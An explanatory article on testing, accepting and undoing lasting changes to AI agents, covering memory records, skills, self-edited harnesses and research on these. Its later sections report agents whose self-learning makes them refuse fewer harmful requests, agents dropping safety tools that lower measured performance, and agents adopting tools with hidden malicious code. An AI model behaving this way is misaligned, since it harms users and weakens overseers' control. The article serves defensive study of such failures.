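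Some methods make testing cheaper, but they suit ranking agents better than approving changes. Ndzomga found that the tasks 30–70% of earlier agents had solved were enough to rank new agents well, which cut the number of tasks by 44–70%. The dropped tasks include the easy ones, and a regression is often a failure on something that used to be easy. Shi and colleagues trained a program to predict from the start of a run whether it would succeed, and stopped the run once the program was confident. This cut the agents' steps by 13–26%, but the predictions were wrong 3–11% of the time, which is too often to establish a failure rate of 0.1%.

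None of these prices depends on where the change is made. Running the same test suite costs about the same for a two-sentence memory record as for an adapter. If lasting changes cost more to verify, it is because they need more test cases, more kinds of case or more frequent retesting.

### Reasons that have nothing to do with the number of calls

**Nobody knows what future inputs will be.** For one afternoon's session, the shop knows its products, carriers and refund policy, but a change that lasts a year will have to work with others. Suppose 2% of next year's requests involve a new kind of delivery locker, and the agent mishandles a quarter of them. That is an overall failure rate of 0.5%, and test cases written this year would not reveal it, however many there were. Abbas and colleagues recommend testing each update on a permanent regression set and on a fresh set with a different mix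 of inputs. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* adds a case to the permanent set for each failure and never removes one.

Test conditions can also differ from live ones. *More compute, more capability*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports that standard tests cap how much computation an agent may use, and that raising the cap changes what it can do. An agent that passes a short test could behave differently when it works for longer.

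**Lasting changes interact.** Twenty memory records make 20 × 19 / 2 = 190 pairs, and two records that are harmless separately can cause errors together. For example, one rule might tell the agent to check the delivery status before refunding, and another to close every complaint within a day. If the carrier's server is down, the agent could reject a claim because it can't check the status in time. Testing each pair with 59 cases would take 11,210 cases, and there are also 1,140 groups of three. Most records are unrelated, so it makes sense to start with pairs that the agent is likely to retrieve for the same request. A lasting change also has to work with records written later, whereas a temporary one interacts only with records that exist while it is active.

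**Later changes build on earlier ones.** Each candidate the shop adopts becomes the incumbent for the next comparison. If ten changes in a row each lower accuracy by half a percentage point, a 200-case test will probably miss all ten losses, and the agent will end up five points worse. The shop can catch this decline by also comparing each candidate with a fixed older version. Tallam similarly recommends regular comparisons against a baseline record of behaviour, with an alert when the total deviation gets large.

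Delay makes a change harder to undo because the agent keeps writing records influenced by it. In a small experiment by Tallam, about two-thirds of a shift in behaviour remained after the agent's original self-description was restored but its newer memories were kept. Tallam concludes that slow review is itself a risk.

**Some changes can't be read.** A manager who reads the refund record can see that it doesn't cover broken goods and write a test for them. A tester can't find such gaps by reading the numbers in an adapter, and so has to look for side effects across everything the agent does. But this reason for more testing depends on the form of the change, not on how long it lasts. A steering vector used for ten minutes is as hard to read as an adapter used for a year.

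### A score for how hard a change is to govern

Tallam combines several of these factors into a score called governance load. For each layer of an agent that can change,

g = μc(1 − r) / (o + ε).

Here μ is how often the layer changes, c is how strongly it affects later behaviour, r is how reversible it is, and o is how easily people can observe it. All four range from 0 to 1. The constant ε, set to 0.05, keeps the result finite when a layer is almost impossible to observe.

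| Layer | Rate of change μ | Effect on later behaviour c | Reversibility r | Observability o | Governance load g |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Character file | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.02 |
| Memory | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| Weights and adapters | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.90 |

Tallam chose these values for illustration rather than measuring them, and calls the score "a conceptual instrument, not a calibrated benchmark". The ranking depends on the values chosen. If the observability of weights were 0.30 instead of 0.15, their score would fall to 0.51, below memory's. The rate of change also affects the scores a great deal. It belongs in the score for someone overseeing an agent all year, but a reviewer approving a single change could reasonably leave it out. Memory would then score 0.87 and weights 4.5.

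The formula doesn't include duration. The character file lasts as long as memory does, but it has almost no governance load because its observability and reversibility are high. The score therefore gives little support to the idea that changes are hard to govern simply because they last.

### Where the rule fails

The rule that lasting changes need more testing works when a longer-lasting change affects more calls before someone can stop it. The rule fails when something other than duration determines the number of calls or the harm.

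A steering vector is temporary by default, but if the harness applies it to all 100,000 calls a day, it produces as many failures in three days as a stored record with the same failure rate. The shop should therefore test it to the same standard, along with any temperature setting that applies to every conversation.

A short session can also need more testing than a permanent change. Suppose the agent could delete the customer database during a single session of 200 calls. To keep the chance of a deletion below 1%, the failure rate has to be below about 0.005% per call, and ruling out a higher rate takes about 60,000 test cases without a failure. Removing the agent's permission to delete is much easier. By contrast, if the shop permanently changes how the agent signs its messages and accepts an odd signature in 5% of them, 59 cases without a failure are enough.

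Some lasting changes need hardly any sampling. If an engineer adds code that blocks refunds above $50, a few software tests at and around the limit can check it, provided every refund passes through that code. The model may still generate requests for larger refunds, but how often it does so doesn't affect whether the limit holds.

Longer-lasting changes aren't necessarily harder to undo, either. Someone who kept the earlier checkpoint can restore the old weights exactly, while it may be impossible to trace everything a memory record has influenced. But an agent with a faulty adapter also writes records, so in both cases the difficulty depends on what the agent did while the change was in place and whether anyone logged it.

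A lasting change can need less testing per use than a temporary one. If a change is used only for a 200-call session, a 299-case test has more cases than the session has calls. If a change stays in force for a year at 100,000 calls a day, even 2,995 cases come to less than one test for every 12,000 calls.

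## Testing changes to memory, instructions, skills and tools

A tester can read a memory record, or run a piece of code, before paying for a single conversation with the agent. It makes sense to do these cheap checks first, because a record that misreports the complaint it came from should fail before anyone spends 300 test conversations on it. A sensible order is:

1. Does the source support the record?
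2. Does the file parse, or the code run, on its own?
3. Does the harness retrieve it when it applies, and leave it out otherwise?
4. Does it fix the failure that prompted it?
5. Does the agent still get its protected cases right, meaning cases it handled correctly before?
6. Does the record still hold after the world changes?

Facts, instructions and code need different versions of these tests.

| Test | Fact ("Our carrier is Norpost") | Instruction ("Check before refunding") | Code (a script that queries the carrier) |
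|---|---|---|---|
| Support | Compare it with the conversation or document it came from | Compare it with the shop's policy and the original complaint | Compare what it does with what someone asked for |
| Isolation | Check the format and required fields | Check that the file loads and fits the prompt | Run unit tests in a sandbox |
| Retrieval | Ask questions that need it and similar ones that don't | Send requests inside and just outside its scope | See whether the agent calls it only when needed |
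| Original failure | Repeat the question the agent got wrong | Replay the faulty conversation | Replay the failed task |
| Protected cases | Ask about similar facts | Run near misses and cases already solved | Run other tasks that use the same tool |
| Changed world | Reread the source at the time of use | Retest when the policy or tools change | Retest when the outside service changes |

For a fact, the first and last tests usually matter most, because the main danger is that the fact is false or has become false. An instruction can be true to its source and still do harm because it applies too widely.

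### Whether the source supports the record

In *Memory Is a Derivation*, Liu and Zhao (2026) audited 400 records that memory software had written from long conversations. Each record cited the passages it was based on. Two AI models independently judged whether the evidence supported every part of a record, and human reviewers agreed with 96% of the labels in a sample. The cited passages did not fully support 42.5% of records in one dataset and 51% in the other. A search through the earlier conversation found support for about 60% of these records, so their problem was poor citations rather than false contents. But 17–21% of all records remained unsupported.

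Many such errors come from combining true statements. In one conversation, a woman hoped to start a sports academy and, separately, had a supportive social circle. In the record, she was actively building the academy with her circle's support. The refund agent could make the same kind of mistake with a customer who reports a missing parcel and later finds it at a neighbour's house. A record that this customer "makes false claims" goes beyond what the conversation shows, and could lead the agent to reject the customer's next honest claim.

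Automatic checks can miss most unsupported records. Liu and Zhao had three models decide which records to admit. Even with the wider search and a separate check on how the facts fitted together, the models admitted 59–89% of the unsupported records. Adding checks can also make models reject valid records. When the models had to confirm four additional true details of a valid record, Gemma's admission rate fell from 93.3% to 2.6% and Llama's from 97.4% to 35.5%, though Qwen's barely changed. For a shop with a few dozen records, having a person compare each one with the transcript is probably better.

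The comparison needs repeating whenever software rewrites the memory. Among records Gemma wrote, the share with altered timing rose from 8.4% to 69.7% by the fourth round of rewriting. The records differed between rounds, so rewriting may not explain the whole rise, but the rise is a good reason to compare each new version with the original conversation as well as the previous version.

### Running it alone and retrieving it

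The isolation test for code is a set of unit tests run in a sandbox, a closed environment where mistakes can't reach real systems. *Instruction-Level Weight Shaping* (Costa, 2025) describes a support agent that writes its own tools. The prototype scanned new code for forbidden strings such as "sudo" and "curl", but a script can contact the network without using any of them. For production, Costa recommends allowing only modules on an approved list, cutting off network access, limiting running time and memory, and requiring each tool to pass unit tests before the agent can use it.

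The refund skill's carrier script needs tests with saved responses for a delivered parcel, a lost one, one in transit, a garbled reply and a timeout. The script should return "unknown" after a timeout. The sandbox should also have a fake refund service, so that a mistake in the test doesn't issue a real refund.

Text can also be tested in isolation. *AutoRefine* (Qiu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) turns an agent's past failures into rules, skills or subagents (helper agents with their own working state), and tests each form differently. It tries a rule on situations that should trigger it and situations that shouldn't. It runs a skill from its stated starting conditions to check whether the listed inputs are enough. It starts a subagent in a fresh context to check whether the subagent returns a proper result and stops. Removing these tests lowered success on 180 travel-planning requests from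 80.6% to 75%.

In retrieval, it is easy to confuse whether the record reached the prompt with whether the agent followed it. The harness's log shows whether the record reached the prompt. If the harness searches for similar wording, it may well retrieve a record about parcels that never arrived when a customer writes that a parcel arrived broken.

Frequent retrieval doesn't show that a record is useful. Qiu and colleagues also tested AgentFactory, which saves past solutions as subagents, on a long series of planning tasks. It used its stored subagents in 79–93% of evaluations while its success rate fell from 34% to 14%.

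### A record for the refund agent

Suppose the shop's policy lets the agent refund lost parcels but requires a person to handle disputed deliveries. The agent proposes this record:

> Before issuing any refund, look up the parcel's delivery status. Issue the refund if the carrier reports the parcel lost. Pass the case to a person if the carrier recorded a delivery or the status is unavailable.

A manager suggests a narrower version:

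> When a customer says a parcel never arrived, look up its delivery status before deciding on a refund. Refund it if the carrier reports it lost. Pass the case to a person if the carrier recorded a delivery or the status is unavailable. For any other claim, follow the usual refund policy.

The table gives the results for an agent that follows each version to the letter. The incumbent is the agent that refunds without checking.

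| Test case | Correct action | Incumbent | Broad wording | Narrow wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. "My parcel never came"; carrier recorded a delivery | Pass to a person | Wrong | Right | Right |
| 2. "Two weeks and still nothing"; carrier recorded a delivery | Pass to a person | Wrong | Right | Right |
| 3. Parcel never came; carrier reports it lost | Look it up, then refund | Wrong | Right | Right |
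| 4. Parcel never came; carrier's server is down | Pass to a person | Wrong | Right | Right |
| 5. A lamp arrived broken | Refund | Right | Wrong | Right |
| 6. The wrong item arrived | Refund | Right | Wrong | Right |
| 7. Customer returned a jacket; warehouse has it | Refund | Right | Wrong | Right |
| 8. Customer paid twice for a delivered order | Refund the second payment | Right | Wrong | Right |
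| 9. Customer asks when a parcel will arrive | Give the status, no refund | Right | Right | Right |
| 10. Customer asks for another customer's address | Decline | Right | Right | Right |

The broad wording passes all four target cases, so someone who tested only missing parcels would adopt it. But it also stops the agent from paying refunds that it used to pay correctly in cases 5 to 8, where the carrier did deliver something. A real agent won't follow either version perfectly, so the shop still has to run the cases. It also has to add an eleventh case for a parcel still in transit, which neither version covers.

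The broad wording fixes four cases and breaks four, so its total of six equals the incumbent's. If the tester had left out the double payment case, the broad wording would have scored one point higher than the incumbent. A rule that compares totals would then accept it, while a rule that checks each protected case would reject it.

Testing near misses like cases 5 to 8 makes a large difference. *When Should Agents Remember?* (Tang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that stores each lesson with a condition for when it applies. Before adopting a lesson, the system runs 8 cases it should help with, 16 designed to expose overuse and 16 that the agent already solves. If the lesson helps but applies too widely, the system gets one chance to narrow the condition. Without the overuse cases, the share of adopted updates that were harmful rose from 3.6% to 10.6%.

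In one run with 380 proposed lessons, the system rejected 101 that had improved results on the target cases enough to qualify. On average, these lessons failed 22.8% of the overuse cases. A test with 16 overuse cases can still miss flawed lessons, since a lesson that fails a tenth of such cases would pass all 16 about 19% of the time.

Qiu and colleagues found something similar with their procedure, which replays the original failures alongside protected cases. Success on the travel requests fell from 80.6% to 70% when they removed the protected cases, and to 64.4% when they removed replay entirely.

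### Self-Harness and its pass counts

*Self-Harness* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lets an agent edit the harness it runs in, including its prompts, tools and runtime limits, while the model's weights stay fixed. The system runs the agent on held-in tasks and groups the failures by cause. The same model then uses these groups to propose several small edits, each aimed at one cause. One accepted edit interrupts the agent after 50 tool messages and tells it to stop repeating a failed approach.

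To decide on an edit, the system counts passes on the held-in tasks and on held-out tasks that the proposing model never sees. If ΔP<sub>in</sub> and ΔP<sub>out</sub> are the changes in the two counts, the system accepts the edit when

ΔP<sub>in</sub> ≥ 0, ΔP<sub>out</sub> ≥ 0, and at least one of them is greater than 0.

An edit that gains ten passes on held-in tasks but loses one on held-out tasks therefore fails. Zhang and colleagues tried this with three models on command-line tasks (Terminal-Bench 2.0), software repairs (SWE-bench Verified) and tasks across several apps (AppWorld). They ran each task twice.

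| Benchmark | Model | Held-in passes, before and after | Held-out passes, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | MiniMax M2.5 | 43.0% → 50.0% | 40.5% → 61.9% |
| | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 15.1% → 36.0% | 23.8% → 38.1% |
| | GLM-5 | 47.7% → 57.0% | 42.9% → 57.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | MiniMax M2.5 | 51.5% → 58.2% | 34.8% → 40.9% |
| | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 20.1% → 42.5% | 18.2% → 39.4% |
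| | GLM-5 | 53.7% → 58.2% | 48.5% → 50.0% |
| AppWorld | MiniMax M2.5 | 51.7% → 62.8% | 45.6% → 55.0% |
| | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 25.0% → 60.0% | 20.0% → 44.4% |
| | GLM-5 | 47.8% → 92.2% | 41.1% → 77.8% |

Many of these gains, such as GLM-5's on AppWorld, are too large to be luck, but GLM-5's held-out gain on SWE-bench is just one more pass in 66 attempts. The held-out tasks were also used to choose which edits to keep, so the final scores on them are somewhat inflated. A fair estimate would need a third set of tasks.

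The rule is also fairly easy to pass by luck. An edit with no effect has about a one in four chance of acceptance if gains and losses are equally likely on each set of tasks and exact ties are rare. Because the rule compares totals, an edit such as the broad refund wording can break one task and still pass if it fixes another in the same set. When several edits pass in the same round, the published algorithm merges them without a separate acceptance test for the combination. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that higher-stakes changes would need a stronger test than pass counts.

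### The Self-Healing Harness: candidate, active and retired rules

*Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification* (Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that runs while the agent is in use and gives protected cases a stronger role. After every turn, an evaluator scores the agent's progress from 0 to 1. If the score stalls or drops and a closer check confirms a failure, the system saves the session as a case and notifies the agent, which can write a rule to prevent the failure.

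In the **candidate** stage, the new rule takes effect on a trial basis. The system replays up to three similar failures and up to two protected cases with the rule in place.

The rule becomes **active** and persists if it raises the relevant score by at least 0.05 on one or more of the failures and no score on any replayed case falls by 0.05 or more.

Otherwise the system retires the rule. If replay isn't possible or is inconclusive, the system watches the next three sessions and keeps the rule if the failure becomes less common.

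Tayebati and colleagues ran agents with and without this system in 16 pairings of four models with four sets of tasks. The models were Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Terra and Luna versions of GPT-5.6. The tasks came from AppWorld, Terminal-Bench and the airline and retail parts of τ²-bench, a customer-service benchmark. The agents proposed 2,306 rules, and the system retired 1,062 of them. Replay settled 383 of those rejections. In 211 of the 383 (55%), the rule had helped with the failure that prompted it but made a protected case worse, so a test of the original failure alone would have admitted it.

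Such damage could be more common than measured, because the system replayed at most two protected cases and didn't choose them for relevance. It could also be less common, because an agent's scores vary between runs and a drop of 0.05 may be chance.

The effect on overall performance was small. The average completion score was higher with the system in all 16 pairings, but the 95% confidence interval excluded zero in only two. In the largest comparison, GPT-5.6 Terra on AppWorld, the score rose from 0.701 to 0.723. The 16 results together are better evidence than any one alone, but they aren't independent because the pairings share models and tasks. Tayebati and colleagues didn't compare the system with one that adopts every rule immediately, so we can't tell whether the testing caused the gains. The system also raised costs by 72% and made runs 1.7 to 7 times longer.

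Watching later sessions is a much weaker test than replay. It has no protected cases. When there is no earlier failure rate for comparison, the system assumes it was 100%, so one clean session out of three is enough to keep a rule. On Terminal-Bench, where replay was unavailable, the system retired no rules. For the refund agent, this test would also mean trying an unproven rule on customers.

Rules that pass testing individually can still lower performance when combined. With GPT-5.6 Luna on AppWorld, the system's advantage fell from +0.017 in the first quarter of the tasks to −0.016 in the last, while the number of active rules grew from 13 to 70. The rules may have conflicted or crowded the prompt. A separate check replays stored cases with all the active rules, but it flags drops of 0.05 on individual cases and did not catch this smaller, more general decline. A team can check for such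 a decline by occasionally running its whole test suite with all the stored rules and then with none.

### Updates that depend on one another

Some records depend on others, so a test of each record alone can accept a harmful update. Suppose the shop extends its refund window from 30 to 60 days. The agent's memory still has the old window but has the correct refund deadline for one customer's order. The agent then proposes changing that deadline to match the 30-day window, which would make the two records agree but leave both wrong.

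In *The Value of Memory in Language Agents*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared four rules for accepting such updates. They used small simulated workspaces with four linked projects each, where a program could check every item exactly. They measured loss, the fraction of items that are wrong after the update. They first replayed 130 updates that DeepSeek Flash had proposed, then ran a new experiment in which each decision affected the next proposal.

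| Acceptance rule | What it accepts | Replayed updates that caused new errors, of 130 | Final loss in the fresh experiment | Fully correct runs, of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept all | Everything | 13 | 0.048 | 8 |
| Atomic | The whole update, if every item passes | 0 | 0.190 | 8 |
| Sequential local | Each item that agrees with the records already accepted | 5 | 0.024 | 10 |
| Ancestral | Each item that passes, if everything it depends on passes too | 0 | 0.024 | 10 |

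The sequential local rule would accept the mistaken deadline because it agrees with the stored window, while the ancestral rule would reject it because the window itself fails. Atomic acceptance also prevents new errors, but it discards good changes along with bad ones. It improved memory in 48 of the replayed updates, compared with 67 for the ancestral rule. In the fresh experiment, atomic acceptance did worse than accepting everything. The ancestral rule did better than accepting everything, but the difference could be chance because its confidence interval includes zero.

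Stricter checking did slight harm with a more accurate model, GLM-5.3-Flash. The model proposed 114 updates, and none caused new errors under any of the four rules. The ancestral rule still blocked some correct changes because records they depended on were wrong, and the mean loss rose from 0.013 to 0.018. The shop equivalent would be rejecting a correct 60-day deadline because the stored window was still 30 days. It would be better to fix the window first and then retest the deadline.

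How strict to be therefore depends on how often the agent's proposals are wrong and how much damage a wrong one does. The experiment also had a complete list of which records depend on which, an advantage most organizations lack.

### Records that go out of date

A record can pass every test when it is written and be false a month later, without any warning to the agent. Ren and Zhang (2026), in *When Nothing Announces the Change*, measured the effect with 787 tasks in simulated apps for payments, messages, music and notes. An agent did each task six times. In one version the database stayed the same, and in the other they changed it after the third attempt without telling the agent, for instance by giving a friend's phone number to somebody else.

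On the 700 main tasks, an agent with ordinary retrieval memory succeeded in 83.4% of the last three attempts when nothing had changed and 18.4% when something had. An agent without memory succeeded in 68.9% after the change. In tasks that required an action, the agent with memory acted on the wrong target, for example by paying a stranger, in 143 of 849 attempts, while the agent without memory did so once. Every change in this test affected the correct answer, so the figures measure the harm from stale records, not how often records go stale in ordinary use.

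To avoid using outdated answers, Ren and Zhang store each answer with the facts it rests on and read those facts again before using the answer. With these checks, the success rate after the change was 70.6%, and one action was on a wrong target. The checks rejected all 537 outdated records at the first attempt after the change and never rejected a record because of an irrelevant change.

People had written those checks by hand for known types of task. On 87 tasks of other types, a model wrote the checks and the agent succeeded 55.9% of the time. That was about the same as with no memory (55.2%) but at lower cost, and well above ordinary retrieval (36.8%). Checking also isn't worthwhile when an answer depends on very many facts, because rereading them all can take as much work as solving the task again.

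The refund agent should never store the delivery status in memory, since it can look it up each time. The refund record can still become outdated, because it depends on the shop's policy and the carrier's status codes. The tester can change each of these in a simulated shop. If the carrier starts using "completed" for "delivered", the agent should pass the case to a person until someone updates the script. If the shop decides to refund all missing parcels under $20, the agent should stop applying the old rule to them.

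### Safety losses from ordinary experience

An agent can also become less safe even when everything in its memory is true and current. Shao and colleagues call it "misevolution" when an agent's own learning takes it in a harmful direction without any attacker. Their coding agent, for example, refused far fewer harmful requests once its memory held strategies from its own past work.

Skills can have a similar effect. *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* (2026) compares runs of the same tasks with and without harmless-looking skills. Of 151 runs that had no detected safety violation without the skills, 50 had one when the agent was given them. This count leaves out any runs that became safer, so it isn't a net increase. When skills continued to develop from ordinary feedback, both task performance and unsafe actions increased, so the changes would have passed a test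 of task success alone.

In nearly half of the newly unsafe runs, the agent committed a violation but never achieved the harmful goal. A tester who checks only the outcome would miss these violations. For example, if the refund agent opens another customer's file and then declines to reveal the address, the reply looks fine, and only the log of tool calls shows the problem.

Customer ratings are a risky substitute for such tests. In Costa's system, an edit goes live immediately and stays if the average rating over the following sessions rises by at least 0.05 stars and the rise is statistically significant. A customer who receives an undeserved refund will probably give five stars, so this test could favour the very habit that the shop wants to remove. (Costa's evidence for the system is a study of the author's own support work, which measured speed and errors and had no other operators.)

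*Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* describes agents that adopt a tool with hidden malicious code, drop safety tools because these tools lower measured performance, or combine tools that are harmless separately but harmful together. For example, one tool might find an order by surname and another might email an order summary. Together they could send a customer's address to a stranger with the same surname. Each tool would pass its unit tests, so the tester also needs tasks in which the agent has both.

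Attempts to make stored experience safer can reduce its usefulness. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) reports that storing examples of refusals made agents safer but worse at legitimate tasks, whereas storing examples of completed harmful tasks made them steadily less safe. In *Practice Makes Unsafe* (2026), one safeguard for an agent that writes its own skills cut the attack success rate in new sessions from 14.7% to 6.7%, but also cut the agent's utility score from 66.7% to 46.7%. A modified version of the safeguard kept most of the safety benefit, with an attack success rate of 8%, and lowered the utility score only to 62.7%.

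The protected cases should therefore include both harmful requests and legitimate ones that resemble them. The refund suite already has a customer who asks for someone else's address. It should also have one who asks for the address on file for their own order, which the agent should provide after confirming their identity.

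## Undoing changes to stored files

Suppose the shop adopts the narrow refund record, which sends a missing-parcel case to a person when the delivery status is unavailable. Some months later the agent edits the record so that these customers get refunds straight away. The next day it adds a rule about gift cards to the same file. Three weeks later the manager notices the extra refunds and wants the old refund rule back.

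Undoing a change to a stored file is quick if the system keeps a version history. *Prime Agent* (Karten, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source harness that keeps one for prompt notes, memories, skills and the specifications of helper agents. The harness applies each edit between turns, records what triggered it and what it was meant to do, and keeps earlier versions so that the edit can be undone. These edits can't alter the base prompt, so the policies written there stay the same whatever the agent learns.

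The manager can restore the whole file from before the edit or reverse only that edit. Restoring the whole file also removes the gift card rule. Reversing only the edit keeps the gift card rule and brings back the old refund rule. The agent has never used a file with that combination, so someone should run the protected cases on it.

### Undo steps that work in one state and fail in another

Undo instructions can depend on the state of the file when they were written. If the undo instruction for the gift card rule is "delete line 12", it will delete the wrong rule once somebody has added a line above that one.

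Sah, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *EvoUndo*, test for this problem before an agent may keep a change to its own harness. Their example is an agent that raises a timeout, the number of seconds it waits for a reply, from 30 to 60. The test has five steps:

1. A capture program records the old value, 30, and the fact that the setting existed.
2. The harness applies the change, and the setting becomes 60.
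3. A recovery program uses the saved record to put the old value back.
4. A verifier compares the result with the starting state, including parts of the harness that the change should not have touched.
5. The system repeats all this from many different starting states.

The last step catches an undo that only works for the state its author had in mind:

| Setting before the change | After the change | Undo that always writes 30 | Undo that uses the saved record |
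|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 60 | 30 (correct) | 30 (correct) |
| 45 | 60 | 30 (wrong) | 45 (correct) |
| No timeout setting | 60 | 30 (wrong) | Removes the setting (correct) |

Sah and colleagues had a model write one change, together with its undo, for each of 600 tasks. The change worked in 478 tasks, but in 197 of those the undo failed the recovery check. None of the 197 involved a simple setting like the timeout. The most failures, 75, involved middleware, a chain of steps that processes each request in a fixed order. To undo an insertion, the program has to restore the chain's order as well as its contents.

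Sah and colleagues gave the model feedback on the failure and up to four attempts to rewrite the undo. None of the four styles of feedback they tried recovered any of the 197. Starting over without feedback recovered six.

To find out why, they built a reference solver, a fixed program that can see the starting states and constructs an undo directly. The operations that an undo program may use make up its recovery language. With a basic language that can restore settings, prompts, tool registrations and routing, the solver recovered 48 of the 197. It recovered 191 with a richer language that adds files, middleware order, event listeners, network connections and the reversal of several changes in sequence.

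Most of the failures, then, happened because the model lacked the operations it needed to write an undo. With the richer language, the model itself recovered 180 of the 197. For the 48 that the basic language could handle, the feedback had been too vague. When the feedback gave the exact places where the restored state differed from the original, the model recovered 38. The size of these gains depends on the model, though. On a sample of 48 tasks that needed the richer language, the main model, gpt-oss-120b, recovered 47 with it, while Qwen3.8-27B recovered 18.

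The final check for each undo was quite small. It used two sets of 20 hidden starting states, one similar to the states used in development and one deliberately unusual, and the undo had to succeed in at least 19 of each. That threshold came from a confidence interval with the lower limit

p − 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/20),

where p is the share of successes. With 20 successes out of 20, p is 1, the square root is zero and the interval has no width, as if 20 successes proved that the undo never fails. In fact, 20 clean cases can't rule out a failure rate of almost 14% with 95% confidence. Sah and colleagues rescored the results with a better interval over all 40 states and every decision stayed the same, so the formula did not distort their counts. But 40 states can still miss an uncommon failure. On 300 new tasks with 100 hidden states each, 8 of the 134 undo programs that had passed on ten development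 states failed the larger check.

A simpler method worked better for ordinary files. On the same 300 tasks, Sah and colleagues made one change, then a second legitimate change, and tried to undo only the first.

| Method | Successes when the second change was in a different part of the harness | Successes when it was in the same part |
|---|---|---|
| Restore the whole harness | 0 of 300 | 0 of 300 |
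| Restore only the values that the first change touched | 300 of 300 | 159 of 300 |
| Run the undo program that the model wrote | 243 of 300 | 131 of 300 |

Restoring everything always failed because it erased the second change. The model's undo programs never succeeded where saved values failed, so a shop should save the old text of a record before each edit and copy it back if the edit has to be undone. Generated undo programs are meant for cases with no old value to copy, such as an open network connection, but Sah and colleagues have not shown an advantage there either. The last column is a warning about the refund file, because the gift card rule is in the same file as the faulty edit. A person should read the merged file before the agent loads it.

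### Behaviour that outlasts the restored file

Even after a file is restored exactly, the agent may keep making the same mistake, because other stored text can also lead to it. The small self-description experiment mentioned earlier is an example.

The agent, which ran on GPT-4.1-mini, gave advice on security and business decisions. Its original self-description included instructions to be careful, thorough and open about uncertainty. The experimenter replaced this description with one that required short, decisive answers with few caveats, and filled the agent's memory with messages from a user whose team hated long analysis and rewarded speed. The experimenter then restored the original description but kept the memory. GPT-4.1 rated from 1 to 7 how strongly the agent's answers to five test tasks showed the short, action-first style. The tasks included an odd-looking payment request and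 a rushed software fix.

The average score was 2.0 at baseline, 7.0 after the change and 5.4 after the restoration. The share of the shift that remained was

(5.4 − 2.0) / (7.0 − 2.0) = 0.68.

The memories themselves contained instructions to work quickly, so they would probably have made the agent faster even if nobody had changed its self-description. The experiment is good evidence that restoring one file does little while another file contains instructions for the same behaviour, but it doesn't show that the changed self-description had a lasting effect of its own. It used only five tasks, and one company's models produced both the answers and the ratings.

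A later pilot addressed some of these weaknesses. It ran GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 on ten security tasks, three times each. The memory this time was a fixed set of 50 technical questions and answers unrelated to the tasks. Instead of a judge, the pilot used embeddings (lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text) to measure how far each answer was in meaning from the unchanged agent's answer.

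| Condition | Distance from original answers, GPT-4o mini | Distance from original answers, Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Changed description | 0.153 | 0.130 |
| Changed description, memory added | 0.196 | 0.184 |
| Original description restored, memory kept | 0.149 | 0.145 |

On average, the distance after restoration was 78% of the distance before it for GPT-4o mini and 80% for Claude Haiku 4.5. The restoration seems to have achieved very little, but the pilot can't separate a residue of the change from a general effect of adding text to the prompt. The 50 items were written in advance, so the restored agent's prompt was the same as that of an agent whose description had never changed and that had 50 unrelated items in memory. The pilot also scored the unchanged agent as zero by comparing each answer with itself, so it didn't measure how much two answers to an identical prompt differ.

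The plan for a larger study, with 2,700 responses, adds one condition that clears the memory and another that replaces it with neutral filler of the same length. The filler condition is more useful, because clearing the memory recreates the original prompt. The published account gives the study's design but no results.

*Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) compares agents that have biased memories with agents that have neutral ones, a control the pilot lacked, and attributes only the difference to the memories' content. Biased memories made tool use worse in every model tested, and even a small fraction of them could produce almost the full effect. Deleting most of the bad records may therefore do little to restore an agent's behaviour.

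### Finding the descendants of a record

While the faulty refund rule was in force, the agent might have written a new memory: "Norpost loses parcels that have no tracking status." This note is a descendant of the edit, and restoring the refund rule does not remove it. The restored rule tells the agent to refund a parcel that the carrier reports lost. If the agent also reads the note, it may treat every missing status as a report of loss and keep paying the same refunds.

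Chae, Luo and colleagues measured the harm from such leftovers in *When Does a Memory Descendant Need Repair?* (2026). They gave a simulated supply-chain assistant 24 facts, six of them wrong, let it store conclusions based on these facts, and later corrected the wrong ones. The assistant answered 90.7% of 462 related questions correctly when an outdated conclusion stayed in memory, and 99.6% when the conclusion was removed.

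The harness needs provenance links, which record the sources of each stored item, to find these conclusions. Software can follow the links from the corrected fact to everything that came from it. Most of those items will usually still be correct. In one set of runs, Chae and colleagues counted 2,630 cases in which a conclusion depended on a corrected fact, and the conclusion was wrong after the correction in only 682 of them.

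The harness may not need to record every link. Chae and colleagues had a model link each conclusion only to the memories that materially supported it. In the longest chains of reasoning, following these links reached about half of the descendants but at least 95% of the wrong ones. Following the same number of randomly chosen links reached about two-thirds of the wrong ones.

Suppose the agent flags a customer for review when at least two of the customer's last four claims were false, and its memory lists three of them as false. Any two of those three justify the flag, so the harness can link the flag to just two. Chae and colleagues call such a set a certificate. If a correction affects neither of the linked claims, the flag stands. If it affects one of them, the agent reviews all four claims, decides again and stores new links.

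If the harness links the flag only to claims whose individual correction would reverse it, it can miss a flag that has become wrong. With three false claims, correcting just one would not reverse the flag, so the harness would store no links. After two corrections the flag would be wrong, but the software would have no link to follow to it.

Chae and colleagues use certificates to prove that stored conclusions stay consistent with the corrected facts, provided the agent applies fixed rules correctly. Free-text notes like the one about Norpost have no such rules. The savings also disappear when every source is essential. On a public test made up of chains of lookups, nearly every descendant needed repair.

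*MEMOREPAIR* (2026) first withdraws everything that might be affected, then restores the items that pass a check, so the agent doesn't act on stale conclusions during the repair. In *PACMI*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) pass a change in one record's validity on to the records that depend on it, but keep outdated records as history, which the shop might need to explain an old refund.

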